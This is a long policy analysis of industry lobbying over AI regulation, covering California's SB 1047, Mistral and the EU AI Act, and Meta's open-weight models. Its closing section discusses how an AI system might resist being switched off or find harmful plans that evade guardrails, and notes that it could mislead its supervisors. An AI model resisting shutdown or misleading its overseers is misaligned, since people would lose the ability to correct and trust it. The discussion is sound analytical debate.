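Midha argued that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would soon cover small companies, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. This was a good criticism of the April bill, but Wiener had added the $100m threshold by the time Midha made it. The new threshold largely fixed the problem, although Midha said it had the same flaw. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100m and the price of computing then halves, the same training run costs $50m and is exempt. A developer would have to perform more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered.

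Midha more reasonably asked which costs, such as salaries or data, counted towards the $100m. The final bill counted only the cost of computing power, at the average market price.

The firm's interviewer also claimed that the bill would have treated an Apple computer from the 1990s as a national security threat, and Midha called this "a great historical example". They had confused the number of operations a computer can perform each second with the bill's threshold, which was 10²⁶ operations over an entire training run. An iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second, according to the firm's own letter to Wiener. At that speed it would need about 200,000 years to reach the threshold.

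The letter made a stronger case. Many AI start-ups, including several in the firm's portfolio, had raised well over $100m to pay for training. Raising $100m would not by itself have brought a company under the bill, because it could spend the money on several models and other expenses. But a start-up that spent more than $100m on one model would have been covered, so Wiener was wrong to say without qualification that start-ups were not.

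The letter also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, "regardless of training costs". Brookings called this a misreading, because a company that fine-tuned someone else's model became a "developer" only if it used a very large amount of computing power. The firm itself quoted the threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the clause set no minimum cost, so cheaper computing could eventually have brought smaller companies under it. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the August amendments added a minimum of $10m. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

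To show how quickly the clause would apply widely, the firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The clause was about fine-tuning covered models, but none of the three was made that way, and none came from a small company.

### Open models and other people's changes

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was the campaign's most respected ally. In a Fortune opinion article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...*, Li (2024) argued that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might delete.

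Wiener had already replied to this argument on 1 July. He wrote that the shutdown duty had never applied to models outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear". The bill's text was less clear than he claimed. The April version referred to copies in the possession of "a person", who need not be the developer. The June amendment limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included unmodified copies, but it mentioned the "covered model" itself without any such limit. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers pointed to this omission, and Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous. The final bill removed the ambiguity. The claim about the kill switch was arguable when Li made it, but false by the time the bill reached the governor.

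The worry about liability for models that other people modify was much better founded. Under the May version, another company could keep altering a model indefinitely and the original developer would still be responsible for it. In a letter to Wiener published by the US House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, predicted that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked in a published letter for responsibility to be "tailored and proportionate".

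The August amendments dealt with part of this. A company that spent more than $10m and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning would have taken over a developer's duties. The original developer would have had to answer for a harm only if its own model had caused or "materially enabled" it. But most modifications are far smaller. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The final bill required developers to consider such changes before release, and a jury might have decided that a developer taking reasonable care would not publish the weights of a model that could help a terrorist once its safeguards were gone.

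This would have made companies more cautious about releasing their most powerful models openly. Supporters could answer that a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people should not be freely available, however useful it is to researchers. Midha compared the rule to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car its driver had modified. That is an exaggeration, because the bill required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every misuse. But even a careful developer would have struggled to predict what a jury would consider reasonable, and no developer can undo an open release after guessing wrong.

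Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. The firm's lawyers correctly objected that the bill's text contained no such condition. They concluded that it would not reach developers outside California, but also argued that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these two claims are in tension.

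Wiener made his own mistake about enforcement. He told the firms in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. Brookings and Calvin both say the August amendments introduced a limit of this kind, so it cannot have been in the bill in July.

Both sides made errors, but the opponents' were larger and more frightening to founders. Andreessen Horowitz's legal letter left out the claim about impossible proofs but did not retract it. Midha's interview was still on the firm's website in 2026, without a correction.

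### From criticising the bill to denying the danger

Many people opposed SB 1047 without denying that AI was dangerous. Li called the bill well-meaning and said she favoured AI legislation. She complained that it did nothing about bias and deepfakes, but she did not discuss the weapons and cyberattacks that were its subject. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that she had misdescribed the bill and offered too little as an alternative.

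In a single interview, Midha first objected to the bill's thresholds and its cost to start-ups, then dismissed the safety concerns behind it. Asked about the biggest threats from language models, he said that legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety". He compared the models to databases and called them neutral technology. He then acknowledged that they might increase the "speed and scale" of attacks, but called it "highly unlikely" that they would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. By the end of the interview, he was describing the safety concerns as "largely science fiction and theoretical".

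Even an unlikely danger matters when the harm could be mass death. Most of the bill also had nothing to do with AI going rogue. Its first two critical harms could involve a person using a model to carry out an attack, the kind of misuse Midha himself wanted governments to concentrate on. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, "It's not science fiction at all," and said people were already trying to cause such harms.

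Lofgren took an intermediate position in her letter. She did not deny the danger in objecting that the bill focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks". It is reasonable to ask for evidence before imposing costs, but if "demonstrable" means that the harm must already have happened, no law could prevent the first catastrophe. Laboratory tests of what a model can do would be a more sensible standard, and SB 1047 would have required developers to carry them out.

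Andreessen Horowitz was more careful in its letter to Wiener, where it called the protection of Californians "a laudable goal" and never described the dangers as imaginary. It argued that the bill's benefits were "essentially nil" because the law already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. The argument is weak because those laws punish the attacker and do not specify what precautions an AI developer should take. Someone prepared to commit mass murder is also unlikely to be deterred by one more criminal charge.

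A claim that changes with the audience may be strategic. The evidence for that is weak here, because an investor gave the interview and a lawyer signed the letter, and lawyers tend to be more cautious about what they assert.

### Whose money was at stake

The venture firms were open about their interest. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers and presented this as a source of expertise. About half the companies that Y Combinator supported were AI-related, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024), which summarised a Politico report. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter were speaking about their own industry.

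Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that raised $230m in initial funding from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other firms, as Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* later reported. Her own article in Fortune mentioned neither the company nor its investors, and its author note described her only as a computer scientist. Lovely criticised the omission and traced the article's influence. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li in opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

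Li should have disclosed the connection, but it does not show that she held her opinion because of money. The final bill would have applied to World Labs only if the company had spent more than $100m of its $230m on computing for one new model, or more than $10m on a very large fine-tuning run for a model the bill already covered. Much of her article was about students and university researchers who depend on open models, a concern that fits her long career at Stanford at least as well as her start-up.

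Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had told the US Senate that the black-box problem was solved, acknowledged his bias after the fight over SB 1047 had ended. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said at a conference in December 2024 (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He thought investors should have a voice in the debate without driving it, and admitted that he had been driving it on SB 1047. His main objection was to liability for developers, which he said broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he conceded that such a break was "maybe" worth making for AI.

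### The Little Tech argument

Four days after Wiener's letter, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a manifesto for start-ups ("Little Tech"). They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, and that successful firms seek regulatory capture, building "a wall of laws and regulations" that new competitors cannot climb. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

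The economic reasoning is partly sound, since a safety audit costs a small developer a larger share of its budget than it costs Google. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies, and SB 1047 exempted nearly all of them. Among the few developers above the threshold, the burden would still have been heavier for a start-up than for a large company, but a start-up able to spend $100m on training one model could also afford legal help with compliance.

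Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, although Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture". His firm's own lawyers wrote that it had drawn objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". There were exceptions, notably Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer but supported the bill. A large company might also oppose a law that hurt its rivals more, because the law would still cost it money. But capture in the sense Andreessen and Horowitz meant requires incumbents to seek the rules, and most of them were trying to stop this bill.

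The argument is stronger for start-ups that build on other companies' models. Lofgren pointed out that small firms have access to advanced open models because bigger firms give them away. If Meta had stopped publishing its weights for fear of a lawsuit, a start-up with ten employees could have lost its main supplier even though the bill didn't apply to it, and the $100m threshold would not have prevented that. The harm would have depended on how many models were both powerful enough to be covered and risky enough to deter their developers from releasing them. According to Wiener, no model released by mid-2024 was powerful enough to be covered.

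### The veto and the milder laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

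Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out small developers, was almost the reverse of the venture firms' warning to founders that it would catch them. He also rejected the dismissive view of AI risk. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto message does not show how much the lobbying influenced him, though the campaign had made a veto easier to defend. Fortune (2024) reported that he proposed having a group of researchers led by Li develop new guardrails.

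Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, drawing on the recommendations of the experts Newsom had convened. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the bill required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It did not include SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom signed it that September.

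By 2025, Andreessen Horowitz was objecting less to the burden on developers and more to the states' power to regulate AI. The firm published a blog post suggesting that some Californian AI bills might violate the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a 2025 interview. Its lawyers had used the same argument against SB 1047. OpenAI also asked Newsom to let AI companies comply with federal standards alone.

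Midha was blunter about New York's RAISE Act, which likewise requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When the state legislature passed it in June 2025, he wrote on X that it was a stupid bill that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. AI investors later spent money against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. The funds had opposed a law with much lighter duties than SB 1047, which suggests that they objected to more than the details of Wiener's first bill. They could reply that fifty state laws would burden start-ups even if each one were mild.

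Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have driven start-ups out of California, because it never took effect. SB 53 is a poor substitute test because it applies to very few companies, creates no comparable liability and came into force only in January 2026. The RAISE Act was not due to take effect until 2027. The 2025 boom in AI investment came before either law applied, so it is not evidence that they are harmless. A proper test would require a study like the one economists made of Europe's privacy law. Even then, the most likely harm to small companies would be hard to measure, because it would be the loss of open models that larger developers decided not to release.

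## Mistral AI, Cédric O and the EU AI Act

Europe fought over AI rules a few months before Wiener introduced his bill in California. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, with the strictest duties for risky ones such as hiring and policing. This approach suited ChatGPT badly, because one model can serve thousands of uses. The European Parliament therefore wanted to place duties directly on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. Critics blamed Mistral, a Paris developer of open-weight models then about six months old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral and advised it on public affairs.

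### The reversal of November 2023

The negotiations broke down on 9 November in a technical committee of the Council, which represents the member states. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the three governments suddenly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had argued that excessive regulation would make them less competitive.

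In a joint paper, the three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets on their models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that these would cover intended uses and the results of bias studies. The governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Fortune (2023) reported that their move had thrown the law into disarray shortly before EU leaders hoped to finish it.

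The French state also had a financial interest in Mistral, which the rules would cover. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, had joined the company's first funding round that June and later joined the second, without disclosing the amounts, according to the French news site Electron Libre. French ministers may still have sincerely believed that Europe needed its own AI developer. Italy took the same side without having a comparable national developer, so lobbying by home companies was probably not the only cause.

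### A former minister's shares

O advised President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister on digital policy from 2017, then served as digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. In July 2022 he founded Nopeunteo, a company of which he is the sole shareholder. Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) and the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the transcript of a French parliamentary inquiry. The PRAIRIE Institute, a Paris AI research centre, says in its biography of O that he also sat on the government's committee of AI experts while he was a non-executive co-founder of Mistral.

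Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) puts Mistral's value after its September 2025 funding round at €11.7bn. At that price, even a 0.1% holding was worth €11.7m.

PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral in the French Senate of trying to weaken the Act. *Portes tournantes*, a report by the campaign group Observatoire des multinationales on officials who move into business, cites O's work for Mistral as a prominent example. It adds that France's transparency authority, the HATVP, had refused to let him join the technology company Atos because the administration he headed had supported the company. In 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on O, though an open file is not a finding of wrongdoing.

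HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) quotes the French legal definition of a conflict of interest, which covers any interest that could influence, or appear to influence, the impartial exercise of a public function. O was no longer a minister when he advised Mistral, so the definition applies more naturally to his seat on the expert committee. The opinion concerned an education company that O wanted to found and did not rule on his work for Mistral. HATVP approved the plan but barred him, for three years after they stopped working together, from lobbying ministers who had served alongside him as part of his work for that company.

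O answered the charge under oath in May 2026. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry's questioning, suggested that his position had shifted between the ministry and Mistral. He replied that it had not changed by one iota and offered to send her quotations. As a minister he had negotiated two EU laws on online platforms, and he still thought them excellent. Those laws put the heaviest duties on the platforms with the most users. He said he would accept strong duties in the AI Act too, for risky applications or for companies with very large numbers of users. He objected only to rules triggered by the technology itself, and said these had entered the text in September 2023. (Parliament had in fact voted for duties on foundation models that June.)

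The timing test is therefore inconclusive. O may well have complained that Europe is too afraid of innovation before he acquired his shares, but he objected specifically to model rules only afterwards, because that dispute came later. His regret over the EU's plan to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, including products for children, is better evidence of his sincerity. His new company sells AI education products to parents, and he acknowledged that those rules were bad for his business. The remark did him little harm, though, because the postponement was already on its way.

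### Rules for uses or rules for models

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, set out the company's position in November 2023, writing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared foundation models to C, a programming language that people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware and strengthen networks, he argued, but nobody regulates C. Cédric O instead compares the models to hammers, which anyone may own but nobody may use to hit people.

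They have a point, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for much legal protection. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview, Mensch has also argued that rules on applications would improve the underlying models, because application makers who are responsible for the safety of their products will demand better models from their suppliers.

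That should work for faults that customers care about. A bank will pay for a model that assesses its borrowers accurately. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's network, because that harm falls on people outside the transaction. If the model is open-weight, an attacker may download the weights and use them directly, with no application maker involved. Police could then enforce a law on uses only after the attack, and only if they found the attacker.

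The comparison with C is also weaker than it looks, because a language model can supply the skill to write malware to someone who lacks it, which a programming language cannot do. Chatelain similarly objected that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was talking about online platforms, but her objection applies at least as well to AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Aviation authorities do regulate engines, which they certify separately from the aircraft. An airline cannot check the design of a turbine, and a company that builds on someone else's model knows even less about how the developer trained it.

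### The 10²⁵ threshold

Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023. The final Act imposes binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A provider may try to show that its model is an exception.

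Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and to give information to other companies. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, even if anyone can download them.

A common rule of thumb shows what this was worth to Mistral:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

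Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters. Even if the company had trained it on 8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), a generous assumption, the training would have taken about 3.4 × 10²³ floating-point operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The three governments had failed to keep binding rules out of the Act, but those rules would have required very little of the open models that Mistral was releasing in 2023.

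Their value to Mistral has fallen as its models have grown. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number is used to estimate training compute. The model would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 32 trillion tokens, which is within the range that developers of open models had reported by 2025.

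O told the inquiry that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations was no problem for Mistral, which had raised plenty of money, but would burden small newcomers with lawyers and paperwork. The cost of computing supports his claim. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14m. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the Act has no equivalent of the $100m minimum that Wiener added to SB 1047. The Commission can raise the threshold, but until it does, cheaper computing will bring smaller companies under the rule. By O's account, the rule protects Mistral from new rivals, so his shares in the company do not fully explain his continued opposition to it.

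He got two details wrong. He said developers above the threshold must seek an authorisation, but the requirement is to notify the Commission. He also complained that the rule ignores whether a powerful model serves the French weather service or a maker of cat videos. A model trained only to forecast the weather is not a general-purpose model, so these duties do not apply to it.

### Microsoft and European independence

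In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a deal with Microsoft. According to TIME, Mistral would offer its models to Microsoft's customers and get access to Microsoft's computing power in return. Supporters of lighter rules had argued that Europe needed its own AI companies, and the most prominent of these was now relying on a large American company.

Mensch thinks independence is compatible with American involvement. He told the inquiry that he and his co-founders had worked at large American companies, saw an oligopoly forming and started Mistral to counter it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), he describes sovereignty as bargaining power that Europe gains by making and exporting some of its own digital services. O added that European start-ups look abroad for money because only investors in the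 United States and the Middle East can put in billions, and that founders can take such money without losing control.

This is a reasonable defence of the deal, but it undermines the 2023 argument. If Mistral mainly lacked chips, capital and customers, lighter duties on its models could do little to make Europe independent. Mensch came close to saying so in March 2025, when he called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but also "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral presumably began talking to Microsoft before it announced the deal, and lawmakers weighing the case for a European champion would have wanted to know about those talks.

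Mistral has since invested heavily in its own computing capacity. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, led Mistral's 2025 funding round, and Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia remained investors.

### How businesses differed from everyone else

One company's lobbying cannot show whether commercial stakes generally shape views on AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, looked for a pattern in responses to the Commission's 2020 public consultation, held a year before it proposed the Act. From the 1,216 responses, they removed those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505. About 40% of these came from companies and business associations.

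Respondents had rated six concerns about AI, including discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They had rated six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, in the same way. The researchers averaged each set and used regressions to estimate a typical score for each kind of organisation:

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
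|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as one would expect if commercial stakes affect views. Technology businesses seemed about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but the evidence for that difference was weak, and they did not want noticeably laxer rules.

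Even so, businesses on average rated mandatory requirements above 4 out of 5. In 2020 most companies asked for a milder law, and few dismissed the risks.

The consultation predated both ChatGPT and Mistral, and its questions were about everyday harms rather than catastrophes. Respondents were also writing to a regulator, so some answers may have been strategic. The gap doesn't show which side is biased, since selection may shape campaign groups as much as companies. The arguments themselves also reveal little about bias. Kajava, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues (2025) found in *Justifying AI Regulation* that industry, academia, campaign groups and public bodies used similar justifications in their responses to the Act, but for different ends.

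### Mistral and extreme risk, 2024–2026

Mensch has a much larger stake than most of those respondents. He owned at least 8% of Mistral in September 2025, which made him worth about $1.1bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that investors valued the company at $24bn a year later.

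Mistral's CEO has dismissed catastrophic risk fairly consistently. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) quotes him calling the fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, "very religious". He added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." He told TIME the same year that he saw no risk in open models, only benefits. In February 2026 he said warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He was more worried that a few companies could use chatbots to influence what people think and how they vote.

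Mass influence is a real danger, and it might well be worse if two or three companies controlled the best models, but it does not make the other dangers smaller. The remark about atheism is more a joke than an argument, since an AI system does not have to be godlike to help someone attack a power grid.

Mensch conceded part of this in May 2026. He told the French inquiry that current models could orchestrate cyberattacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, as The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* reports. He argued that the French army should not let Anthropic's powerful Mythos model scan its code, because the army would come to depend on an American supplier. He claimed that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws. Mistral works with the French defence ministry, so he was also recommending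 his own product. If Mistral's models can do this, attackers can use the open ones too, and it is hard to claim that publishing them carries no risk. He could still argue that defenders gain more than attackers.

Mistral's record on the Act is mixed. In July 2025 it joined dozens of European companies in an open letter asking the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. Soon afterwards it still signed the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect that August. By May 2026 the EU was preparing to amend the Act and delay the rules for high-risk uses, the delay that O regretted. Mistral and the other signatories had asked for this postponement too, although Mensch had argued in 2023 that uses were what the law should regulate. The companies had a practical excuse, because the technical standards they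 needed for compliance were not ready.

O asked the inquiry whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act, though he had already mentioned that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, had recently raised €1bn within weeks for a new European company. The question was still fair, because few founders have LeCun's reputation and his success is little evidence of how the Act affects unknown ones.

Mensch became more combative in 2026, as some American developers called for regulation. In June, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of a "marketing of fear" meant to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that Mistral repeated in September that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position. The suspicion is reasonable, but Mistral also has a commercial reason to want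 its larger rivals' warnings ignored.

Later that month Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up developing the most advanced models. The charge of negligence is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. If leading developers have been careless with powerful models, governments have a good reason to impose safety duties on the developers themselves, as Parliament wanted to do in 2023.

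## Meta, Yann LeCun and the case for open-weight models

Meta argued for open models before Mistral existed. It released its first Llama model in February 2023 and became the best-known Western publisher of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the business argument for them. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, was the most eminent researcher to dismiss the danger from AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn that AI could be catastrophic.

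### Why an advertising company gives models away

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36bn in one quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models, so they lose customers to free models of similar quality. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also expected competition to stay so intense that publishing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*).

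Mark Zuckerberg expected several benefits from releasing Llama's weights. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama for free. Meta had earlier published its designs for servers and data centres, and he said it saved billions of dollars once suppliers standardised on them. To use invented figures, if Meta spends $10bn a year on running AI models and outside programmers find a way to cut that cost by 5%, Meta saves $500m a year.

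Zuckerberg wrote less about the damage to rivals. Economists would call AI models a complement to Meta's apps, meaning that people want more of the apps when models get cheaper, because cheap models help people make posts and businesses make advertisements. Meta therefore gains when the price of AI falls, while companies that sell access to models lose. Llama's licence suggests that Meta had competitors in mind. It required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the models, a condition that affected few companies besides Meta's largest rivals.

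Under a ban on publishing powerful weights, Meta would have lost these advantages but kept its advertising business intact. It therefore had less at stake in open models, relative to its size, than Mistral did. Meta also had a broader interest in light AI regulation, which it has pursued by spending on elections.

### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's first argument is that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He wants to replace them with "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of actions. He supported his argument against language models with two calculations in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

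The first compares a language model with a small child. A large model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens of text, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the language model, so LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world does not come from text. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before. Children born blind still grow up to be intelligent, and developers no longer train their models on text alone.

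The second calculation is about mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that these errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error, independent of the others, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 0.005%. LeCun acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption. It fails when a model can detect a mistake and go back to correct it, or when another program checks its output.

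Mathematics has since provided an example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof checkers. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, LeCun's formula would give the whole proof about one chance in 36 million of being free of errors. The formula does not apply because Lean rejects faulty steps, which can then be repaired.

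LeCun had already allowed for such results. In Seoul that October, he said that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that AI could prove theorems while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026).

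The proof therefore did not refute what LeCun was saying by then. Gary Marcus, who had criticised Fei-Fei Li over SB 1047 but is sceptical of language models, called the result amazing and stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the models for months (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson and expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

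Marcus is right that one proof does not amount to general intelligence. But a model that needs expert guidance can still be misused, because a skilled attacker can provide that guidance. The exceptions for mathematics and software also weaken the argument that language models are too limited to be dangerous, because attacks on computer networks and much AI research are software work. A model can do both without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

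LeCun has underestimated language models before. In early 2022 he thought no model could learn from text, for example, that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. Chatbots got this right within about a year. He may still be right that robots will need a different kind of AI, and he predicts that the industry will recognise the shift by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. By December 2026, however, language models could do serious harm without matching human intelligence in every respect.

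### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's second argument is a more careful version of Andreessen's. He told Fridman that the urge to dominate is hard-wired into social species such as humans and chimpanzees, but that orangutans, which are mostly solitary, lack it although they are nearly as clever. He argued that intelligence alone therefore does not produce a wish for power, and that an AI system would have one only if somebody built it in.

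LeCun may be right about the biology, but an AI system could seek resources and resist interference without the urge. As with Andreessen's argument, the reply is that doing so makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, saying that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. LeCun answered that designers would include safeguards in the objective, and that only a very stupid designer would leave them out.

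The systems he wants to build would have such safeguards. In simplified form, the machine would predict the results of each possible plan a, and then choose the one that

minimises task cost(a), subject to g₁(a) ≤ 0, g₂(a) ≤ 0, …

Each g is a guardrail that the machine may not cross, such as a limit on how fast a robot's arm can move when a person is nearby. This design is sensible for dangers that engineers can measure. A formula for "do not mislead the people supervising you" is much harder to write, and a capable planner could find harmful plans that no guardrail covers.

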